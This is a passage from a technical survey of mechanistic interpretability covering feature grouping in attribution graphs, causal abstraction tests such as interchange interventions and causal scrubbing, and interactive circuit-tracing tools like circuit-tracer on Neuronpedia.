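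Some clusters had effects that matched their labels. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues switched off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off a cluster that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%. Most clusters had little effect by themselves.

They also studied a prompt that led Llama to give dangerous advice about pills in 28% of its responses. Switching off a cluster of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%. Switching off another cluster, labelled "urgent medication reminders", reduced it to 0%, but Arora and colleagues think those neurons help the model follow instructions in general. Steering a cluster can therefore have a large effect even if its label misdescribes what it does.

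### Sorting by responses to test prompts

A feature's activity on one prompt often fits several labels. Birardi and Paulo's method, first released in November 2025, uses test prompts to narrow down the labels (*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, 2026). A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five similar sentences that use them differently. For the Dallas question, one of these test prompts is "The capital city of Texas is Austin".

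One feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, probably helps the model say "capital". The feature is most active on "is" in the original prompt, but on the probes it is sometimes most active on "the" or "as" instead. All three words come just before "capital" in these prompts.

Fixed rules use these activity patterns to label each feature. A feature that is most active on the same word in at least 80% of the probes counts as a detector for that word. A feature in layer 7 or later that is instead most active on grammatical words such as "is" counts as a "say X" feature, where X is a nearby content word. A feature whose activity is spread over the whole sentence counts as representing a relationship, and most others count as representing a broader concept. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Anyone can check why a feature is in its group, but Birardi and Paulo tuned the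 cut-offs on a few pilot circuits and did not measure how much the groups depend on those cut-offs.

They tested the groups by trying to swap one state for another. They suppressed the features for the original city, state and capital, amplified those for the target, and checked whether the model named the target state's capital. For each swap, they tried all seven combinations of the three kinds of feature and searched for an intervention strength that worked. They repeated this search with two controls. One used random features from outside the groups, matched for number and layer, and the other used the features with the most influence in the graph.

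| Task | Swaps | Supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The controls matter because almost any strong intervention can damage an answer. In three of the four tasks, intervening on random features suppressed the original answer more than intervening on the supernodes did, but didn't steer the model to any particular alternative. So making the model give a specific different answer is much stronger evidence that a group has the right label than a drop in the right answer's probability, which is weak evidence. However, the method's success rate was low for painters, and all four tasks involve the same kind of two-step factual recall.

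### Sorting by written descriptions

The simplest of these methods uses a language model to sort the features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini on graphs of transcoder features from Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini first writes a short description of each feature, based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, leaving out any that seem irrelevant. It sorts the remaining features in batches of 50, mostly into existing groups. Finally, it merges equivalent groups and removes irrelevant ones. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features.

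Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a member of the group. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated features in the group.

| Grouping | Right feature | Right texts | Features in groups | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
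| By people | 66.6% | 81.8% | 34 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 27 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 89 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 208 | 8.3 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |

The large gap on the first test probably exaggerates the annotator's advantage. The wrong options were features left out of the groups. People grouped only a small part of each graph, so some of the features they left out may also have fitted the description. This would also explain why the annotator's score jumped when it could sort every feature. The annotator also formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the first test uses. On the second test, which uses the original texts, people and the annotator did about equally well.

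Patel and colleagues also wrote 100 questions about the capital of the state or country that contains a given place. In 97 cases, the annotator produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas for Dallas. It missed a relevant feature in two of the other three graphs, and the third had none. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely, even when the model had originally answered wrongly.

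Finding a step is easier when you already know what it is. GPT-5 mini received the question and the model's top three answers, and its training data presumably included the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Its instructions require it to take names from the feature descriptions, but this information could still help it group the features.

The annotator did much worse on about 200 addition problems. Earlier work had found separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum, but only 12 of the annotator's 1,885 groups described an arithmetic mechanism. About two thirds described tokens in the prompt, such as a particular digit or the plus sign. On a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups still scored 87% and 70% on the two tests. High scores therefore show that a group's members have something in common, but the groups may still not show how the model gets its answer.

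Automatic annotation may be most useful for finding graphs worth studying by hand. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had another language model rate how interesting they were, then read ten of them and found two interesting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and later "of the Flathead River". Features for rivers were active when it predicted "Fork", although the sentence hadn't mentioned water. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign of planning, but the features might also reflect a simple association between highways and rivers.

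### How many nodes remain

Arora and colleagues look for features with the same causes and effects, Birardi and Paulo look for features that respond consistently to test prompts, and Patel and colleagues look for groups with clear names. The studies also use different models, types of node and tests, so their results don't show which of the three methods is best.

| Grouping | Nodes to sort | Nodes in groups | Groups |
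|---|---|---|---|
| By people, 15 graphs | About 585 | 34 | 7 |
| By GPT-5 mini, same prompts | About 585 | 208 | 8 |
| By people, Dallas question | – | 21 | 5 |
| By probe prompts, Dallas question | 1,182 | 458 | 8 |
| By attribution profile, set of capital-city questions | – | All | 64 |

The first two rows give averages per graph. The number of groups barely changes as the number of grouped features rises from 21 to 458, so it is a poor measure of how complicated the computation is. For attribution profiles, the researchers chose the number of groups themselves.

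Larger groups account for more of the computation. On the Dallas question, the 458 features have a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the 21 features that people had picked. Even with the larger groups, nearly half of the influence from the prompt to the answer doesn't run through the supernodes, so a diagram of eight boxes leaves it out.

A small group can still be enough to steer the model. Birardi and Paulo used the human groups to amplify Dallas, Texas and Austin in questions about the other 49 states. The model changed its answer to Austin for 38 of them, compared with 40 when they used the automatic groups. The extra features may therefore add little for changing the answer, although they help explain how the model reaches it.

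Grouping also works less well on some kinds of node. When Patel and colleagues applied their method to neurons on the capital-city questions, the annotator placed 32 of 148 neurons per graph in groups, compared with 27 of 45 transcoder features. For the question about Burlington, the annotator found a Vermont group among the transcoder features but not among the neurons. This suggests that many neurons don't represent a clear concept. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the neuron graphs were larger and probably included more nodes that mattered little to the answer.

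### Merging repeated steps in advance

Near-duplicates also arise because several layers can write the same signal. In many models, residual stream vectors get much longer from layer to layer, so a signal written early becomes relatively weaker unless later layers amplify it. An ordinary transcoder reproduces only one layer, so each layer that amplifies the signal needs its own feature. This can produce chains like the seven Copenhagen features.

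A cross-layer transcoder can merge such a chain during training, because a feature in layer 1 can do the amplifying itself, so researchers don't have to group the copies afterwards. Merging also makes it easier to trace a path back to the prompt, because a path breaks if any feature in it is missing. If a transcoder had a 90% chance of capturing each feature in a chain of seven, it would capture the whole chain only 48% of the time.

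But merging can hide how the model works. Suppose the original model passes the Copenhagen signal from layer to layer, and a researcher removes it halfway through the layers. The later layers have nothing to amplify. In the cross-layer version, the feature in layer 1 still writes to those layers directly, so the two models would respond differently to the removal.

Grouping features into a supernode hides less than merging steps in the transcoder, because a reader can still open the group and see the order of its members. If the transcoder merged the steps during training, the graph doesn't show them separately, so a researcher would have to trace the same prompt with ordinary transcoders or intervene on the original model layer by layer to look for them.

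### What a group can hide

Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure how coherent their groups are and left readers to judge. They also chose not to measure whether their simplified diagrams are sufficient, so a convincing diagram could leave out something the model's output depends on. Formal tests of such diagrams treat each group as a variable in a smaller causal model.

A group that suits one prompt may not suit another. The three "Digital" features are interchangeable when the model uses only the word's first letter, but if it had to copy the word exactly, the difference between features for "Digital" and "digital" could matter. Two prompts can also activate different features from the same broad category, so a "say 'during'" group on one prompt may have no features in common with a "say 'during'" group on another. The shared name doesn't show that the model uses the same mechanism on both.

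Clustering over many prompts gives each neuron a fixed group, but it may separate neurons that have similar roles. Arora and colleagues give two neurons a similarity of 0 if they never occur in the same circuit, so a neuron that represents Texas and one that represents Ohio might end up in different clusters. A person who wants to explain the general method might prefer a single box for "the state".

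Grouping can also merge consecutive steps. Ameisen and colleagues could tell such steps apart for addition problems, but suspect that in less structured tasks they put features with different roles at different depths into broad groups such as "unknown entity" or "harmful request". If so, the single box for "harmful request" in a diagram may contain much of the computation a reader wanted to understand.

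## Replacing a circuit with a smaller causal model

A box diagram of a circuit is accurate only if changing one box has the effects that the arrows suggest. To test this, researchers can build a small causal model by treating each box as a variable and writing a rule for how it depends on the others. The model correctly summarizes the network if interventions on its variables have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. Researchers call this relation causal abstraction, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability in *Causal Abstraction* (2025).

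In symbols, let $L$ be the network, $H$ the small model, and $\tau$ a translation from the network's states to the small model's variables. For every input $x$ and every intervention that sets some part $I$ of the network to a value $i$, the definition requires

$$\tau\big(L_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\big)=H_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the small model's terms must give the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the small model. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that this relation could be a gold standard for interpretability, provided that a person can understand the small model.

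### Testing one variable

Suppose a network adds three digits, $a+b+c$, and researchers think it computes $S=a+b$ along the way and holds $S$ in a particular group of neurons. To test this, they run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and store the activity of those neurons. Then they run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and replace the neurons' activity with the stored values. This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a specific prediction about the result. If they are right, the network should add $S=9$ from the source to $c=3$ from the base and output 12. Neither input normally gives 12, since their sums are 15 and 6.

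Getting 12 would rule out some alternatives but not others. Every digit in this source is 3 higher than the matching digit in the base, so the output would also be 12 if the neurons held $b+c$ or $a+c$. A less regular source, such as (2, 4, 7), separates these cases:

| What the neurons hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 12 | 9 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 12 |
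| $a+c$ | 12 | 11 |
| $a$ only | 9 | 7 |
| $a+b+c$ | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and measure the interchange accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the small model's prediction. If the neurons held only $a$, the prediction for $S$ would still be right whenever both inputs had the same $b$, so the accuracy on random digits would be 10%. On a task with two equally likely answers, a wrong hypothesis can score 50%, so the same percentage can mean different things on different tasks.

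A variable like $S$ shortens the explanation because it discards detail. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, and the small model does not distinguish between them. The small model also omits how many neurons represent $S$ and how many edges lead to them, so a correct one can be equally short for a circuit with 50 edges and one with 50,000.

### Finding where the network stores a variable

Early users of the method had to guess which parts of the network to test. A wrong guess could make them miss structure that was there, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out. They also usually assumed that each variable had its own group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how this assumption can fail.

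The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons compute

$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1.8. It gets every input right. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and try to swap in the source's value of $x_1$. Both values should then be 1, so the answer should be "true". But if one swaps the first neuron, the sum is $0.60+0.94=1.54$, and the network answers "false".

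The network does keep the two inputs apart, but each neuron mixes them, because the pair of neuron values is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If one undoes the rotation, replaces the first number and reapplies the rotation, the neurons take the values 0.60 and 1.28. These add up to 1.88, and the answer is "true".

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and their coauthors introduced, learns such rotations. Researchers choose a layer and how many dimensions to give each variable. For each pair of inputs, the method rotates the layer's activity on both, copies the values in the variable's dimensions from source to base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to bring the output closer to the small model's prediction. Dimensions not assigned to a variable keep their base values. *Addressing divergent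 representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as a place for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. The proposed model has two variables, each representing whether one pair matches. In the first layer, the best rotation had an interchange accuracy of 100%, compared with 60% for the best group of neurons found by brute-force search. Both figures are for the input pairs used to learn the rotation. An alternative model, in which the network stores the first object and does the rest in one step, scored about 50%, no better than chance. Both models give the right answer to every ordinary input, so only interventions could distinguish them.

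They also studied how BERT, a language model from Google, judges whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" instead of "taxi", but negating both sentences reverses the relation. The small model has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. It also reached 100%. But the researchers could split the dimensions for the word relation almost perfectly into one part for each word, which showed that BERT had stored the two words separately and had not yet computed how they were related.

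The same could happen with the sum. If the neurons held $a$ and $b$ separately, swapping both would give 12 and 9, exactly as if they held $S$. Only a finer test, such as swapping $a$ alone, would show that the addition comes later. Perfect interchange accuracy can therefore support a short summary that is right about the output but wrong about when the network computes it.

Researchers originally had to find the number of dimensions by trial and error. A later version of the method, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied to the language model Alpaca, learns that number along with the rotation. Researchers still have to propose the small model themselves.

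### Testing a whole explanation at once

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to test a complete explanation, including its claims about what doesn't matter. The method replaces each activation with one from a random input that is equivalent according to the explanation. If an activation is irrelevant under the explanation, its replacement can come from any input. The method makes all these replacements together, working backwards from the output. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

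Scrubbing tests whether the output stays the same, whereas an interchange intervention tests whether it changes as predicted. For the sum (1, 2, 3), scrubbing could take $S$ from (3, 0, 8), which also has $S=3$, and $c$ from (7, 5, 3). These inputs add up to 11 and 15, but the output should still be 6.

Redwood Research tested an explanation of a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. According to the explanation, two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones. A third head checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. More detailed versions of the explanation also describe how the heads get this information. On a scale where 0% is the loss with shuffled labels and 100% is the original model's loss, the explanation scored 88% with these details for the first two heads, 84% with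 them for the third, and 72% with them for all three. The full explanation was so detailed that a single test run could combine activations from 51 different inputs.

The 72% overstates how good the explanation is. It corresponds to a loss of about 1.2, while a classifier that ignored the string and always gave the same probability could reach 0.57. The scrubbed model still classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so the explanation captures some of what the model does. The high loss comes from the scrubbed model's confident mistakes.

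The usual short account of induction heads says that they use an earlier head's record of the preceding token to find what to copy. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35% of the performance on text where induction is likely to help. Redwood Research raised the figure to 86% by letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, adding paths from the first layer, and treating three heads that attend to repeated tokens as a special case. This longer account includes much of what the heads do that the short one leaves out.

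Later work found that scrubbing can also be too lenient. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on artificial graphs with known answers. Scrubbing could usually identify correct explanations, but some wrong ones passed because the replacements lowered the loss on some inputs and raised it on others. If the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.3 on half the inputs and rises to 0.7 on the rest, the average stays at 0.5. Scrubbing also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data.

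Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later wrote that its negative results had helped convince the team to give up interpretability research. He doubts that anyone has explained a non-toy model very faithfully, and he came to think researchers should judge explanations by whether they help with a practical task. Another researcher replied that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up well. The circuits that Gao and colleagues found in weight-sparse models also fail the test, so the difficulty isn't limited to dense models.

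### The indirect-object circuit as a causal model

The 26 heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit fall into seven classes, and the basic algorithm needs only three of these. One can simplify the algorithm further to a causal model with a single variable, which records whether the first or second name occurs twice. The causal model then outputs the other name.

This can be tested with two prompts. The base prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its first name is repeated, so the answer is "Mary". The source prompt is "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". Its second name is repeated, so the answer is "Anna". If the activity copied from the source into the base encodes the position of the repeated name, the rest of the computation should treat the base's second name as the repeated one and output "John". If the activity encodes the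 final answer instead, the output would be "Anna".

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) tested this one-variable model on Pythia models. In the fully trained Pythia-410m, which has 384 attention heads, a learned rotation at the middle layer gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy. For prompts of this kind, one yes-or-no variable can therefore predict the results of many interventions on a large network.

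The variable doesn't show which heads are involved or how they work together. An account that describes the classes of heads does, so it can also predict what happens when someone disables a class. An account with only the three main classes would wrongly predict that disabling the name movers stops the model from producing the answer, because it leaves out the backup heads that take over. Adding the backup class corrects the prediction but makes the account longer.

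Negative name movers are easier to miss because they lower the right name's score. Redwood Research uses them as an example of how an incomplete explanation can pass scrubbing. If scrubbing removes their influence, the model gets better at the task, which can hide the damage from another error in the explanation. According to Shlegeris, the team got mediocre results when it applied scrubbing to the indirect-object circuit.

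A small model can also merge different mechanisms. Franco and colleagues found that the same name mover in GPT-2 small receives different signals depending on which name comes first, but the variable for the repeated name does not distinguish the two cases. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the indirect-object circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs. The small model summarizes the circuit well on the standard template, but researchers have to state in their explanation that the summary is limited to that template.

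### When the translation does the work

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues showed for toy networks that several small models can pass the same test. Sutter, Minder and their coauthors proved that, given a few assumptions, researchers can fit any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it if they may use any reversible translation, however complicated.

The most important assumption is that each layer's activity still identifies the exact input. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it, and that the network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order. Language models seem to meet these conditions at least approximately.

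The sum shows why such a result is possible. After a swap, the layer contains part of the source's state and part of the base's, a combination that ordinary inputs generally don't produce. A sufficiently flexible translation can identify both inputs from the two parts, compute the small model's prediction of 12, and produce a state that makes the network output 12. It could do the same for $b+c$ or any other proposed variable, so the algorithm would be in the translation rather than in the network.

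This also happens in practice. When Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a flexible nonlinear network, the one-variable model of the indirect-object task reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a task comparing two pairs of objects, accuracy exceeded 80% in an untrained network. In a trained network, rotations worked much worse in the last layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network stored its variables. This difference disappeared when a nonlinear network replaced the rotation.

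One reply is to allow only rotations or other linear translations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks have done so. This makes the restriction reasonable for now, but researchers who search only with linear tools are unlikely to find counterexamples. In Pythia-410m, the accuracy of linear translations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope if they reflect the model's own computation. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally, and the linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

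Linear translations can also find structure in random networks that are wide enough. Geiger, Wu and their coauthors ran distributed alignment search on untrained networks that performed at chance. The search couldn't raise interchange accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A high score is therefore stronger evidence if the same search fails on an untrained network of the same size.

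Another reply is to test the translation on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on other data. In Sutter and colleagues' tests on the indirect-object task, the flexible translation worked on new prompts that used names from the learning data, but its accuracy was low when the names were new too. The test inputs therefore have to differ from the learning data in ways that a memorized translation can't handle.

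Researchers can also count the translation as part of the explanation. Sutter and colleagues compare their problem to an older debate about probes, which are small networks trained to read a property from a model's activations. Some researchers in that debate proposed measuring a probe's complexity or description length along with its accuracy. Counting the translation makes the BERT summary much longer. The two-variable model fits on a few lines, but its word-relation variable occupies 256 of 768 rotated dimensions, and specifying where they lie takes $256\times 512=131{,}072$ numbers.

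### Finding the variables automatically

In all these tests, a person must first propose a small model, which is hard when nobody understands the behaviour yet. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can find a causal abstraction without a proposed model if the system has low-rank structure, meaning that many of its parts affect others through a few shared factors. For example, if 1,000 neurons influence 1,000 others only through three weighted sums, about 6,000 numbers describe the connections instead of a million, and the three sums are natural candidates for the abstraction's variables.

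The paper proves a result about systems with this structure but does not give a new algorithm. Circuits in language models may not have this structure, though the assumption is at least plausible when a computation is spread over many components that do similar jobs, as in the larger Pythia models. A person would still have to work out what the variables mean.

The automatic methods for grouping features also produce candidate variables, but their tests are less strict than interchange interventions. Birardi and Paulo came closest when they swapped one US state for another, but they searched for an intervention that worked for each swap. In a strict interchange test, the source input fixes the new values in advance, so the researcher can't adjust them to get the right answer.

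## Interactive tools for reading large circuits

Before researchers can group features or propose a causal model, they have to look through the graph and guess how it works. Even a pruned graph is usually too large to take in at once, so they use interactive tools that display one part at a time. Ameisen and colleagues built such an interface for their attribution graphs. In 2025, Anthropic released free software for tracing circuits in models whose weights are public. Neuronpedia, an open-source website for exploring the internals of language models, lets people run the software in a browser. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software works.

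### Reading the Dallas graph

One graph on the site traces how Gemma 2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The screen has four panes. The largest shows the graph, with the prompt along the bottom and the answer at the top. Another lists the strongest inputs and outputs of the node the reader selects. A third shows texts that activate the selected feature and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The last holds the nodes the reader chooses to keep.

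The reader first sets the cut-off. The annotated version that Hanna and colleagues link to has a cut-off of 0.6, which keeps fewer nodes than the usual 0.8. From "Austin" at the top, the reader follows strong inputs back towards the prompt and opens each feature to see what it responds to. One layer 21 feature in this graph is active on the last word, "is". An earlier automatic label described it as a mix of locations, political words and code. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that a newer method labelled it "cities", because the tokens the feature promotes most were all cities.

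Other features are active on "Dallas" and relate to Texas. The reader pins the nodes that seem to matter, which copies them to the last pane along with the edges between them. The annotated version has 26 pinned nodes: the answer, the prompt words "capital", "state" and "Dallas", and 22 features. Someone has sorted 19 of the features into five supernodes, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital city. The web address stores these choices, so anyone who opens the link sees the same selection.

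The pinned nodes suggest that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to the capital of Texas. To test this, the reader can change the strength of a supernode and run the model again. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) reports that suppressing the Texas supernode changed the answer to Albany, the capital of New York, and suppressing the "capital" supernode changed it to Texas. Each time, the model seemed to lose one step and keep the other. Lin calls this strong evidence but not proof.

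Hanna and colleagues ran a more specific test with a different set of transcoders. They used a similar question about Oakland to find California features, then activated those features on the Dallas prompt at ten times their original strength and multiplied the Texas features' activations by −4. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

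### What the tools show and what readers can change

The tools differ in the models they cover and in whether a reader can test a guess without leaving the page.

| Tool | Models | What it shows | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's published graphs | 18-layer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features, error nodes and edges | Trace paths, select and group nodes |
| circuit-tracer, run locally | Open models of up to 27 billion parameters | The same kind of graph for any prompt | Also label nodes and set features to any value |
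| circuit-tracer on Neuronpedia | Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B | The same, with automatic labels | Also share graphs, and intervene on Gemma 2 2B |
| Attention graphs on Neuronpedia | Qwen3 1.7B | Also attention nodes and what drives them | Generate and explore graphs |
| Viewer for weight-sparse circuits | OpenAI's Python model | MLP neurons and the residual stream entries they use | Browse neurons and their connections |

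The largest models in the table come from the PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* version 0.5.0, which was uploaded from a copy of the original code repository. The page lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. Hanna and colleagues had tested the software on models of up to 14 billion parameters. They recommend a graphics processor with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models.

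Long prompts are a problem even on suitable hardware, because the number of active features grows with the number of tokens. By default, the software includes at most 7,500 features. If 235 features were active per token, as in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 32-token prompt would reach that limit. The software also traces only the ten most likely answers, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability. In August 2025, Neuronpedia accepted prompts up to 64 tokens long, though Lin expected to raise the limit soon. For prompts longer than 16 tokens, readers could stretch the graph and scroll sideways.

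The original method doesn't explain why a head attends to a particular token. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes how the attention graphs address this. The research group OpenMOSS trained sparse replacements for the attention layers as well as the MLP blocks. When a reader selects an attention node, the interface lists the features and pairs of features that contributed most to directing attention from one position to another. This gives the reader an explanation to test, but also another list to read for every attention node.

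Gao and colleagues released their weight-sparse models along with code for displaying the circuits. Neuronpedia then worked with OpenAI on a viewer for one of these models. It shows a neuron in the middle of the screen, lines for the residual stream entries it reads and writes, and, at the sides, other neurons that use the same entries. Positive and negative values both carry meaning in this model, so each neuron has two sets of examples. One neuron is strongly positive on the Python keyword `for` and strongly negative on the function `sorted`. Lin and colleagues warn that they haven't fully validated the viewer. It also covers only MLP layers, so in a circuit like the one for closing a string, a reader could look up the neurons that detect quotation marks but not the attention head that copies the type of mark to the end.

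Other tools from 2026 use the same graphs or models. A program by Michael Kenney counts motifs in any graph that Neuronpedia can display. Weightpedia, by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, lets readers look up a single weight in the weight-sparse model and see the texts on which removing it has the largest effect.

### How an interface can mislead

The cut-off can hide many small contributions that add up to a large one. Suppose five features each supply 10% of the answer's input and a hundred others supply 0.5% each. If the reader keeps only the five, half of the input is hidden. If the hundred weak features all relate to Texas, together they contribute more than any single node shown. Keeping more nodes would show them, but as a hundred separate nodes that each look unimportant.

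Following the strongest input at each step has a similar weakness. If the strongest input supplies 30% at each of three steps, the resulting path accounts for 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of the influence on the answer. Readers may mistake this path for the main explanation because they clicked through it, but the other 97.3% of the influence came through other paths.

A diagram of supernodes can also make the order of steps look clearer than it is. In the annotated Dallas graph, the Texas step and the step of choosing a capital overlap for most of the model's depth, though the single arrow between their boxes could be read as meaning that the first finishes before the second begins. The six Texas features are in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20, and the four features for saying a capital are in layers 7, 16, 17 and 21. A feature can influence only later layers, so only 14 of the 24 pairs can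 have an edge from the Texas feature to the capital feature.

The example texts can also mislead, because they show a feature where it is most active, not where the reader is studying it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* traces the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" in GPT-2 small and examines the feature with the strongest edge to the answer "18". In its examples, the feature is active on the larger years in passages full of dates, which suggests that it compares numbers. Goodfire then calculated the feature's direct effect for about a hundred starting years. It favoured high endings regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Goodfire suggests that the examples and the calculation may disagree because the calculation isolates one feature, while the examples come from the whole model.

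Readers can also pick evidence that fits their explanation. Goodfire's researchers started from a list of up to 160 influential features and presented a selection with especially clear or interesting interpretations. They disclose this, but someone who sees only the selection can't tell how many features made no sense. Similarly, a reader who can change an intervention's features, strength and layers may eventually get the expected answer even if the explanation is wrong. Writing down the prediction and settings beforehand helps, as does repeating the intervention on random features, which Birardi and Paulo did.

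The choice of layers to intervene on can also make a correct guess look wrong. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the features for "Analytics" act mostly through other features in layer 13 and beyond. When Ameisen and colleagues intervene on a range of layers, they hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed, apart from the change they make. If the range includes the features that should pass the effect on, those features can't respond, and the intervention seems weaker.

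These precautions wouldn't prevent every mistake. In the same graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention, which the graph leaves out. They also hold attention patterns fixed in their interventions, so suppressing the features for "National" wouldn't reveal such an effect unless they let the patterns change.

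Hanna and colleagues demonstrate circuit-tracer by reproducing two earlier findings, the Dallas circuit and the separate features for language and content in a Spanish prompt. These examples show that the software works, but the researchers already knew what to look for. A controlled study could give people graphs of models whose mechanisms are known, let only some of them use the interactive controls, and ask everyone to predict the results of new interventions. A few of the graphs could include a plausible but wrong path, to test whether the tool helps people notice mistakes or makes them more confident in a bad explanation.

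### Letting a language model read the circuit

People who rely on Neuronpedia's labels already delegate part of the reading to a language model, and automatic grouping delegates more of it. They could also ask a model to read the whole circuit and report what it does. Arora and colleagues argue that language models will be essential for this, because even if researchers could break a model into clean parts, someone would still have to describe those parts and their interactions in ordinary language. They also mention a more direct approach, which is to train a language model to translate another model's internal activity into text. Neuronpedia hosts one such tool, called Natural Language Autoencoders.

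Researchers disagree about how reliable automatic labels are. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from them but generally found labels written by people more reliable. In 2026, Arora and colleagues found that, on average, a language model described the inputs of a group of neurons about as well as a human expert did and described its outputs much better, though the results varied between groups. For the inputs of the group that promotes "Austin", the expert's description scored 0.67 and the model's 0.44. For the outputs of the "state" group, the expert's description scored 0.48 and the model's 0.81.

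A label with a good score may still not predict what happens when someone intervenes. In the experiment on dangerous advice about pills, Arora and colleagues switched off a cluster of neurons labeled "medication safety deflection". Dangerous advice fell from 28% of responses to 0%, although one would expect an increase from the label. They also give another cluster in that experiment two different names, "urgent medication reminders" and "medical pronouns".

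A person reading a language model's report would still need to test it. They could ask for specific predictions about interventions and new prompts, then test those predictions without letting the model revise its explanation. Checking a few labels is less informative. If 10 of 200 labels were wrong, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about a third of the time. A single wrong label on a central node could also make the whole explanation wrong, so it makes sense to check the most influential nodes first.

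The person would also have to check what was missing from the language model's input. If the graph omits attention or replaces much of the computation with error nodes, even a better reader can't recover the missing information from the graph alone. If language models do the checking, their mistakes may not be independent. In the study of pill advice, language models wrote the descriptions, scored them, condensed them into labels, and judged whether Llama's responses were dangerous. A person could read a sample of the responses, or use tests that don't need a judge, such as whether the probability of "Austin" falls.

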